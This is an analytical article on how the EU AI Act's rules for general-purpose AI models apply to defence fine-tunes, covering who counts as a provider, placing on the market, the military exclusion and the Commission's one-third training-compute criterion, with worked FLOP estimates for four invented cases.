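# Defence fine-tunes of general-purpose AI models under the EU's downstream-modifier rule

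## The rules that apply when a general-purpose model is adapted for defence

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Part of it concerns general-purpose AI models, which perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and which other firms can build into many applications. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. A firm can adapt such a model for a special purpose by training it further on its own material. A defence derivative is a general-purpose model that has been further trained for military or defence use.

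Whoever develops a general-purpose model and first supplies it on the Union market is its provider and has duties under the Act. The Act is less clear about people who modify the model afterwards. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but no article sets out when the person who did the fine-tuning also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative one-third criterion, under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

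Under Article 2(3), the Act does not cover AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This raises the questions of whether a derivative that only armed forces will use escapes the duties attached to the most capable models, and whether the original model's developer must assess foreseeable military fine-tuning as part of its own duties. The answers depend on who changed the model, whether anyone supplied the modified model on the Union market, how much compute the change took and how far the military exclusion reaches.

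### Models, fine-tuning and systems

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets in a pre-training run. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. This run builds the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning continues the procedure from the finished parameters on a smaller, chosen body of text. A contractor that chose field manuals and staff orders would end up with a model of the same size whose answers draw on military vocabulary and procedure. The European Commission counts fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps computers carry out.

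The original provider is the developer that first placed the unmodified model on the Union market. A downstream modifier is a separate actor that changes the model and is not acting on the original provider's behalf. A model is placed on the market when someone acting commercially supplies it in the Union for the first time, whether for distribution or for use. A free download can qualify.

The Act also has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A planning tool for a military headquarters would be a system. It would contain a model, a user interface, a store of documents, access controls and perhaps a filter on what the model may answer. The rules for models continue to apply after someone has built the model into a system. A contractor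 that sells a ministry a finished tool can therefore be the provider of a system and, if it has changed the underlying model enough, the provider of a model too. The distinction is important in defence cases because the wording of the military exclusion refers to systems.

### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers all general-purpose AI models. The Commission's indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. This compute threshold is roughly what is needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The criterion is not conclusive in either direction. For example, the Commission describes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which meets the criterion but is not a general-purpose model because its range of tasks is narrow.

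Providers in this tier have four main duties under Article 53, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes in some detail:

- They must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and hand it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.
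- They must give separate documentation to firms that want to build the model into their own systems, so that those firms understand what the model can and cannot do.
- They must have a policy for complying with Union copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the reservations that rights holders have made.
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

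Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. For a downstream modifier who becomes a provider, a provider's duties cover only the modification. This limit helps a defence contractor less than it helps others, because the public summary of training data would cover exactly the data the contractor added.

The upper tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"), whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower marker. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase.

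Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the Union market and can spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on, among other things, public health, safety and public security. Because the definition includes foreseeable negative effects, the original provider's position on military fine-tuning is a serious question.

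Providers of systemic-risk models must meet all the lower-tier obligations and four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including risks from the model's development, placing on the market or use. They must also track, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The AI Office regards the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident. The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout a model's life, with more thorough rounds at intervals and before key decisions.

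Article 52 also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notification can be due before training finishes.

A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence, makes the parameters and basic technical information public, and does not charge for access. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

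Providers in either tier can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models. Those that don't follow it can use other adequate means, but the European Commission expects them to explain how their measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information.

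### The standing of the guidelines

The one-third criterion is not in the Act. It is the Commission's interpretation, set out in guidelines that do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A contractor that stays under the criterion therefore has a good indication of how the AI Office will treat it, but no assurance about what the Court would decide. The Commission also reserves the right to assess each situation individually.

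The test in the Commission's guidelines is whether a modification leads to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute figure is an indicative criterion for that change. The Commission puts it more bluntly in its FAQ, where modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. The guidelines are the better authority because the FAQ is a summary for a wide audience.

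Some cross-references in the guidelines point to the wrong paragraph. Three passages that belong to the preceding bullet lists have their own paragraph numbers (21, 42 and 59), and later cross-references appear to follow a count that leaves them out. The references to "paragraph 60" for the one-third criterion should be to paragraph 63, and those to "paragraph 115" for the meaning of training compute should be to paragraph 118.

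The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as soon as practical experience, court rulings or changes in technology and the market make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It does not appear to have done either yet. On 1 May 2026 the guidelines' download page offered only the text of 18 July 2025.

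The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but that delay does not extend to general-purpose models. In Chapter V, which covers those models, the Omnibus changed only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission itself now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking utmost account of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the Union. Paragraphs 94 and 99 of the guidelines still describe the earlier arrangement.

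Everything else that bears on a defence derivative is unchanged: the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10^25 presumption, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the military exclusion. One amendment outside Chapter V could matter to a developer that builds a product on its own model. The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office, with some exceptions, the sole supervisor of an AI system when the same provider, or companies within the same undertaking, developed both the system and its underlying model. This can apply to a defence product only if the military exclusion does not remove the system from the Act altogether.

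### When the duties apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

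Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the later date still applies. The Commission does not spell out what this means for defence work, but its position fairly directly implies that a developer keeps the 2027 deadline when it makes a defence version of its own 2024 model. It also implies that a contractor gets no extra time if it changes the same model enough to become a provider and first supplies the result in 2026, because the result is a new model.

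### Four cases

Four invented cases cover the main variants. They all start from the same open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download. It has 400 billion parameters, all of which are used to process each token. A company trained it on 15 trillion tokens and first released it on the Union market after 2 August 2025, so the later deadline does not apply. By the Commission's standard approximation, the training took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has both tiers of duties, whatever the licence.

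- Case 1: A defence contractor downloads the model, fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of military text and sells the result to a ministry of defence. The added text is minute beside the original 15 trillion tokens, though it may have a marked effect on what the model can do for a soldier or an analyst.
- Case 2: The same contractor trains the model on 6 trillion further tokens and sells that version to the ministry. This is closer to a second pre-training run than to ordinary fine-tuning. A body of text that size would probably have to include a great deal of general or machine-generated material alongside the military part.
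- Case 3: The original developer makes the defence version itself. No downstream modifier exists, so the one-third criterion has nobody to apply to, and the developer's existing duties for the base model come to the fore.
- Case 4: An armed force downloads the model, fine-tunes it in-house and supplies it to nobody. A public authority can be a provider under Article 3(3), so being an arm of the state does not settle the matter. The difficulty is whether anyone has placed this version on the market at all.

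## Who made the change, and whether the result was placed on the Union market

Before considering the size of the change, an assessor has to establish who modified the model and whether anyone then supplied the modified version on the Union market. Both questions follow from point 3 of *Article 3*, which defines a provider as a person or body, including a public authority, that develops a general-purpose AI model or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. An organisation that develops a model but supplies it to nobody does not meet this definition.

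The Act gives duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, but its rules for general-purpose models cover only providers, as the European Commission notes in its FAQ. A contractor or ministry that handles a defence derivative therefore has model duties only if it is the model's provider, although it may still have duties for a system that contains the model.

### Whether the model itself has changed

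Some adaptations leave the model unchanged. A contractor can write standing instructions that precede every query, connect the model to a library of field manuals, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", so it gives no exact boundary between the model and the rest of the product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and finds that definitions were often ambiguous at this boundary. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface.

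By that definition, the instructions, the library and the filter belong to the system, so a contractor that adds only these has not modified the model. Fine-tuning modifies the model because it alters the parameters. The proposal has no legal force, but it fits Recital 97, under which a model becomes a system when someone adds further components such as a user interface.

### Versions made by the original provider

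The European Commission treats all development of a model by the original provider, or on its behalf, after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle (guidelines, paragraph 23). This applies both before and after the model's first release. The Commission says it uses a broad notion of a model because providers use techniques such as distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), quantisation (storing the parameters at lower precision) and merging the parameters of several versions, which make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

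This largely settles Case 3. The developer that fine-tunes its own model on military text has made another version of a model it already provides, however much training it does. If the developer itself had carried out the training in Case 2, with 6 trillion further tokens, the result would still be the same model on the Commission's reading, whereas a contractor that did identical work might become the provider of a new one. The developer would begin a new lifecycle only with a new large pre-training run, such as training a defence model from scratch.

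For the purposes of the Act, all versions that the same provider derives from the same large pre-training run are one model. This holds even when the provider does significant further training on a released model and markets the result under a new name, as the European Commission observes providers often do. A developer that sells its defence version as a separate product line, with its own name and price list, therefore still has the duties it had before. An outsider may be unable to tell whether two products share a pre-training run, and the Commission accepts that the answer may depend on technical details that are not public.

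The rule is open to challenge. Under Recital 97, models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", and that sentence isn't limited to changes made by outsiders. The Commission says it uses the broader notion for legal certainty and describes this as its position "for now". A court could decide that a developer's heavily retrained defence version is a new model. That would change little in Case 3, because the developer already has both tiers of duties for the base model and would have to meet them for the new one too.

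### Acting on the original provider's behalf

Under paragraph 60 of the guidelines, an actor is a downstream modifier only if it does not act on the original provider's behalf. If the developer in Case 3 hired a contractor with security clearances to do the fine-tuning, the result would stay within the lifecycle of the developer's model. In Cases 1 and 2 the contractor downloads the parameters and works on its own account, so it is a downstream modifier. The open licence does not make it the developer's agent, because the developer permitted the change but did not ask for it.

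The Commission does not define "on its behalf". It comes closest in the FAQ, where it discusses the words "has developed" in Article 3(3) and recognises that the firm that trains a model may not be the one in charge of the development contractually, economically or technically. It says that who has authority over the training is to be assessed case by case, with contracts as one factor. The same facts seem relevant to a modification. An assessor would want to know who ordered the work, who pays for it, who chooses the data and who may decide what happens to the result.

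A defence subsidiary of the original developer is a harder case. It is a separate legal person, so it is arguably distinct from its parent. But if it adapts the parent's model on the parent's instructions, it acts on the parent's behalf and there is no downstream modifier. A subsidiary has a better argument that it is a downstream modifier if it takes the model under an ordinary licence and develops its own product.

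### Fine-tuning through an API

The contractor in Cases 1 and 2 has its own copy of the parameters. Many commercial models, however, are available only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune through the API. A contractor using this service uploads its training examples, the developer's servers carry out the training, and the adapted parameters stay there. The contractor can query the adapted model but cannot copy it, inspect its parameters or keep it running if the developer withdraws it.

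In footnote 12 of its guidelines, the European Commission uses fine-tuning through an API as its example of when control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. It does not state who the modifier is in that case. The natural inference is that a developer that keeps the weights has modified its own model at a customer's request, so the adapted version remains within the original model's lifecycle. A defence contractor that was the customer would then not be a downstream modifier, however much military text it uploaded. It could still become the provider of an AI system if it built the adapted model into a planning tool and sold the tool.

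There is good reason to treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the change. Only the developer can test the adapted parameters directly, secure them against theft or withdraw them, and a provider has to be able to do these things. It can also be argued that the modification is the contractor's in economic terms, because the contractor chose the data, paid for the training and is the only party that wanted this version. The Commission's wording leaves room for this view, since control is one factor and the assessment is case by case.

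In defence work, different parties may hold the two kinds of control. A ministry with classified training data may refuse to upload it to a commercial service and instead ask the developer to send engineers to a secure site. The engineers fine-tune the model on the ministry's computers and leave the resulting parameters there. Paragraph 23 covers development "performed by the provider", which suggests the version belongs to the developer's lifecycle. Footnote 12 points towards the ministry, which holds the only copy. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. A developer that accepts such work may have to document a version it can no longer open, so its contract should guarantee the access it needs.

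### Commissioned models and joint projects

Under Article 3(3), an organisation that has a model developed for it can be a provider without training anything itself. In the European Commission's example, actor A is the provider if it has actor B develop a model on its behalf and then places that model on the market. A ministry that commissioned a derivative and licensed it to defence firms could be in A's position.

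The example does not cover a ministry that commissions a derivative and keeps it for its own use. On one reading, the contractor is the provider because it developed the model and supplied it to the ministry. On the other, the ministry had the model developed, the contractor sold only a development service, and no one has placed anything on the market. The first reading is stronger for an ordinary procurement contract. Under paragraph 57 of the guidelines, someone who develops a model and first makes it available to a downstream actor on the Union market is its provider, and a contractor that hands over a finished derivative under its own product name fits that description well. The second reading becomes plausible when the ministry supplies the computers and data, directs the training and owns the parameters throughout, because the contractor then never has a model of its own to hand over.

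The Commission expects the coordinator of a consortium usually to be the provider, though the consortium itself may be. Both cases apply only if the consortium places the model on the market. Partners in a joint defence project would be wise to agree at the start who will supply the derivative and under whose name, although their agreement will not bind the AI Office if the facts are different.

The guidelines give no example in which the original developer is one of the partners. If the developer does the training, the wording of paragraph 23 favours treating the result as the same model, even if the other partners contributed the data. If a contractor leads the project, runs the training and keeps the parameters, the developer's technical advice alone should not make the derivative the developer's version.

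### What counts as placing on the market

Article 3(9) of the Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Recital 97 lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies among the ways a model can be placed on the market.

The European Commission's further examples include cloud services, web chatbots and apps. The example most relevant to defence is a model that a supplier copies onto a customer's own infrastructure. A ministry with secret networks is likely to want this arrangement, with the parameters on its own servers and no connection to the supplier. The Commission's example shows that a model can be on the market in the legal sense even if the public cannot obtain it or learn that it exists.

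The Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of placing on the market. One customer is enough under the handbook, which gives little support for treating a single bespoke delivery under a classified contract as outside the market. Making available concerns each individual product, whether the manufacturer made it as a single unit or in series. It requires an offer or agreement, after the manufacturing stage, to transfer ownership, possession or some other right from one person to another. Physical handover is not essential.

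The Blue Guide also describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The relevant factors include the regularity of supply, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. The guide gives charities and hobbyists who supply things occasionally as examples of suppliers who normally fall outside this description. A defence company that sells one derivative to one ministry is plainly acting in a business-related context.

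The wording of the military exclusion supports the same conclusion. The current text (consolidated version of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*) excludes AI systems "placed on the market, put into service, or used" exclusively for military purposes. The words "placed on the market" would be unnecessary if a purely military sale could never count as placing a system on the market.

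A supplier usually places a bespoke product on the market when it delivers the product, not when it signs the contract. Under the Blue Guide, an agreement made before manufacture is complete does not itself place the product on the market. A contractor that wins a tender in January, trains the derivative over the summer and hands it over in October places it on the market in October.

The contractors in Cases 1 and 2 both modified the model on their own account and supplied the result on the Union market. Under paragraph 62 of the guidelines, each is the provider of a new model only if its change is also significant, which the one-third criterion is meant to indicate.

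The name on the derivative also matters little under the Commission's approach. The Blue Guide is stricter and treats a modified product as new whenever someone other than the original manufacturer sells it under their own name. The Commission relies on the Blue Guide for the idea that important changes can create a new product, but it does not adopt the rule about names, and its test in paragraph 62 leaves no room for that rule. A contractor that lightly fine-tunes the model and renames it should therefore be safe under the guidelines, though a litigant could use the Blue Guide against it.

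In Case 3, the developer placed the model on the market when it first released the parameters. Its sale of the defence version to the ministry is a further supply of the same model, not a new placing on the market.

### Trials and exports

A contractor may lend the ministry a prototype before any sale. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that high-risk AI systems have a regulated route for real-world tests and that general-purpose models appear to have none. Practices such as private previews for selected organisations may therefore fall between development and release.

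Under the Blue Guide, transferring pre-production units for testing similarly does not count as placing them on the market. A trial in which the contractor's staff run invented scenarios on the ministry's premises should count as development. If staff officers begin to rely on the prototype for actual planning, the contractor will find it hard to argue that it has not yet supplied the model for use.

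Under the Blue Guide, goods manufactured in a member state for export to a third country are not placed on the Union market. By that rule, a German contractor that delivers its fine-tuned model only to an armed force outside the Union has not supplied it on the Union market, even if all the training took place in Germany.

### Models that arrive from outside the Union

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are established. An American contractor that sells its modified model directly to a ministry in the Union is in the same position as a European one.

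A model can reach the Union inside someone else's product. Suppose a contractor outside the Union makes a derivative and supplies it there to an integrator, which builds it into a planning tool and sells the tool to a European ministry. Under paragraph 58 of the guidelines, the model counts as placed on the Union market once the integrator places the tool on that market or puts it into service there. If the contractor's changes were large enough, it is then the provider of the derivative, even though it never dealt with anyone in the Union.

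The contractor can avoid this by excluding distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use as part of a system meant for the Union. The European Commission then considers the integrator to be the provider of the model. This applies even to an integrator that has done no training, because its status follows from the exclusion clause in the licence and not from any modification. It therefore cannot rely on the one-third criterion. An integrator should check whether its supplier has excluded the Union market before selling there.

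The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act, and without this rule a model could reach the Union with no provider. But the rule is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), which defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed. An integrator that licenses a finished model has done neither, so it would have an obvious ground for challenge if the AI Office imposed model duties on it. The rule may also have less effect in defence cases, because it depends on someone placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the military exclusion may take that system out of the Act.

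None of this affects the base model in the four cases, since its developer released it in the Union directly.

### In-house use by an armed force

The armed force in Case 4 is distinct from the developer and does not act on its behalf, so it is a downstream modifier. However, it has not placed anything on the market within the ordinary meaning of Article 3. It has not supplied the model to another person, and a state that equips its own forces is not carrying on a commercial activity.

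The Act's term "putting into service" covers own use, but Article 3 defines it only for AI systems. Article 2(1)(a) likewise applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The drafting is not fully consistent, since Article 2(6) and (8) refer to models being "put into service", but those provisions are exemptions and can hardly create a new duty for models.

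The Blue Guide has long taken the same approach. A product that someone manufactures for their own use is not placed on the market unless the relevant legislation covers own use. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) notes that the 2022 edition added an example suggesting that a manufacturer does place products on the market when it supplies them to its own employees. Cooley thinks this appears to conflict with the older guidance, which the same edition keeps. An armed force that issues a model to its soldiers resembles the manufacturer in the new example, but one inconsistent example is weak authority against the general rule and the wording of the Act.

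The guidelines pose a more serious difficulty for the armed force. The European Commission lists two kinds of internal use among its examples of placing on the market: use that is essential to a product or service the organisation offers to others, and use that affects the rights of people in the Union. The first seems meant for businesses, and national defence is hard to describe as a service to third parties. The second could easily apply. A derivative that ranks soldiers for promotion, screens recruits or searches the communications of people in the Union probably affects people's rights, although one that translates maintenance manuals does not. The Commission adds in its FAQ that internal use counts "at least" in these situations, so it has not ruled out others.

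*Recital 97* exempts a provider's own model from the model duties when the provider uses it for purely internal, harmless processes. Under the same recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which includes own use. This rule could apply to an armed force that builds its fine-tuned model into a planning tool for its own headquarters. The rule is slightly circular, because it applies to "the provider" of a model, and nobody is a provider before the model has been placed on the market. Its effect also depends on whether the military exclusion removes the planning tool from the Act.

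The recital also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". CERRE reads this as an exception to the exemption for internal use, so an organisation could lose the exemption if its modification pushes a model into the systemic-risk tier. The base model in Case 4 is already in that tier. If the armed force trained it heavily enough to become the provider of the derivative, the derivative would also be presumed to be a systemic-risk model, and on CERRE's reading even purely internal use would bring duties. The statement can also be read more narrowly, since the recital provides that the duties begin once a model is placed on the market. "Always" would then cover every systemic-risk model on the market, but not one that was never placed there.

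The narrower reading seems stronger when applied to an armed force. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot add an element the article lacks, and Article 3(10) requires both a supply and a commercial activity. In-house military use involves neither. The broader reading is still a real risk because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. That risk is greatest where a force has retrained the model on a large scale and uses it in ways that affect people's rights. A force that has only lightly fine-tuned the model would not become a provider even if it had placed the derivative on the market, so the choice of reading does not affect it.

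The position can change if the armed force later shares its derivative. A transfer between two branches of the same state may involve only one legal person, and then there is no supply in the Blue Guide's sense. Giving a free copy to an allied army in the Union is a supply, since the Act does not require payment, but a gift between governments would not normally be a commercial activity. If the force licenses the derivative to a defence company, or passes it to a state-owned firm that sells it, there is probably both a supply and a commercial activity, and the assessor has to measure how much the force changed the model.

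## Measuring the change against the one-third compute criterion

Whether the contractors in Cases 1 and 2 are providers depends on how much they changed the model. Paragraph 62 of the European Commission's guidelines requires a significant change, and paragraph 63 gives the one-third criterion as an indication of one. Paragraph 64 sets substitute thresholds for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it.

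The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model in ways that matter to regulators and to firms building on it. It also expects the modifier to have used a significant amount of data, which would justify requiring a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission believes its provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. These reasons support a high threshold but do not explain why it is a third rather than a quarter or a half.

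An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), used fixed compute thresholds. A modifier would have taken on the lower tier of duties above roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP and, if the base model was a systemic-risk model, the upper tier above roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The light fine-tune in Case 1 takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so the draft would have made the contractor a provider with lower-tier duties.

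The final version uses a relative threshold because training on a given body of text takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover a modification of a large model but not the same modification of a small one.

Because the criterion is only indicative, a modifier above the one-third threshold could still argue that its change was not significant, but it should not count on succeeding. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's briefing for modifiers, treats compute above a third as enough to create a new model.

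### Two ways to estimate compute

The European Commission lets providers choose their method of estimation and describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips that did the training:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H their peak theoretical speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the modifier calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

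One of the Commission's worked examples is a one-billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the contractor in Case 1 would need about 2,700 chip-hours, or less than two days on 64 processors. The contractor in Case 2 would need about 8.1 million chip-hours, or roughly 34 days on 10,000 processors.

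The architecture-based approach counts the operations that training requires. A neural network learns through pairs of passes. The forward pass produces a prediction, and the backward pass works out how each parameter should change to improve it. Training compute is the number of these full passes multiplied by the operations in each. For some large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token, the Commission accepts an approximation:

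C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. The Commission's examples include a model that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. A defence contractor with a small classified archive might also train on it several times, and each pass would add to D.

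### Why the comparison comes down to tokens

Suppose a contractor fine-tunes all the parameters of a dense model and leaves its architecture unchanged. P is then the same for the modification and the original training, and it cancels out along with the factor of six:

(6 × P × D_new) ÷ (6 × P × D_original) = D_new ÷ D_original

The contractor's share of the original compute is therefore roughly its own token count divided by the original developer's. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the four cases, the figures are:

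| | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 100% |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 33.3% |
| Case 1 | 2 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.013% |
| Case 2 | 6 trillion | 1.44 × 10^25 | 40% |

The contractor in Case 1 would have to train on its military text 2,500 times to reach the one-third threshold. On these figures, it is not a provider of the model, but the contractor in Case 2 is.

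The shortcut fails if the contractor enlarges the model. Suppose the contractor adds layers that bring the model to 500 billion parameters and then trains the whole model on 4.2 trillion tokens. The token count is 28% of the original, but the compute is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35% of the original.

The formula can also understate the compute used to train on very long documents, because it leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the passages the model handles at once. In a footnote, the European Commission treats this work as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the passage length, which is true of practically every language model. But the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites for the formula compares passage length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters.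 In a model with layers about 16,000 units wide, this work could increase the compute per token by as much as two thirds when training on passages of 128,000 tokens. A contractor that fine-tunes on whole manuals or case files would do better to use the hardware-based approach.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The European Commission's April draft defined P as the number of parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines define it as the total number but offer the formula only for some dense models. Using the total for Composer 2.5 would overstate its compute more than thirtyfold. This error cancels out of the one-third comparison if the modifier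 makes it for both the original model and the modification, but not if the modifier compares its compute with a fixed number of FLOP.

### The 30% error margin

A provider's estimate must be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. It also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

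The margin is wide enough that Case 2 could fall on either side of the one-third threshold. If the contractor reports 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, the true amount may be between about 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25. That is 28% to 52% of the original model's compute if the original figure is exact. If the original figure is also an estimate with the same margin, the true share could be between 22% and 74%.

More generally, if both figures can be off by the full margin of error, an estimated share between about 18% and 62% means the true share could be above or below one third. For this base model, that range corresponds to 2.7 trillion to 9.3 trillion tokens. Case 1 is far below one third whatever the errors.

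A contractor cannot use the margin to pick the most convenient number in the range. A contractor that knows its own token count and the original developer's has little reason to doubt a share of 40%, and any error in the shared parameter count cancels out. The share is less certain when the figure for the original model's compute comes from press reports or the contractor has only rough records of its chip use. The guidelines do not settle who gets the benefit of the doubt. In a close case, the AI Office would probably have to return to the test in paragraph 62 and ask how much the model has changed.

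The European Commission's April draft was much stricter. It accepted approximations that altered the result by less than 5%. With that tolerance on both figures, the share in Case 2 would be between 36% and 44%, so the contractor would be above the one-third threshold.

The compute figures come from the companies themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU has no independent technical means of checking them or of finding out whether a company has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

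### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. The developer must record this figure for the AI Office, but the European Commission does not list it among the things developers must tell firms building on the model. To estimate it, a modifier can count an open-weight model's parameters from its files, but the developer may never have published the number of training tokens.

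The fallback in paragraph 64 applies only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it either. The threshold then depends on the type of base model:

- For a systemic-risk model, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

For the base model in the four cases, the fallback threshold is considerably stricter than the ordinary criterion of one third of the original compute. A contractor would reach the fallback threshold after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for the ordinary criterion. Training on 2 trillion tokens would use 13% of the original compute, which is well below one third but above the fallback threshold.

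The fallback is stricter than the true one-third threshold whenever the base model's compute exceeds the figure used in the fallback, as it does for every model classed as having systemic risk because it passed 10^25 FLOP. The difference can be even greater in the lower tier, where a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has a true threshold 50 times higher than the fallback. The fallback is more lenient only for unusual models, such as one the Commission has designated as having systemic risk although its compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

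A modifier therefore usually benefits from knowing the original model's training compute. A contractor planning a large training run should ask the developer for this figure during licence negotiations, because without it the contractor can become a provider. In the four cases, the parameter and token counts are known, so the contractors can estimate the original compute and must use the ordinary criterion.

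### What counts as training compute

The European Commission counts training compute in two ways (paragraph 118). For a model without systemic risk, it counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or when a provider is assessing whether a model has it, the Commission counts the cumulative compute used to train the model, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

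These definitions refer to models, and the guidelines do not explain how to apply them to a modification. The natural reading is that the same rule applies to the modification as to the original model, since otherwise the comparison would be between different quantities. The contractors in Cases 1 and 2 start from a systemic-risk model, so they should count compute cumulatively.

The choice of rule matters most for synthetic data, text that a model generates for training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the cumulative count includes the forward passes that produced it, even for samples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

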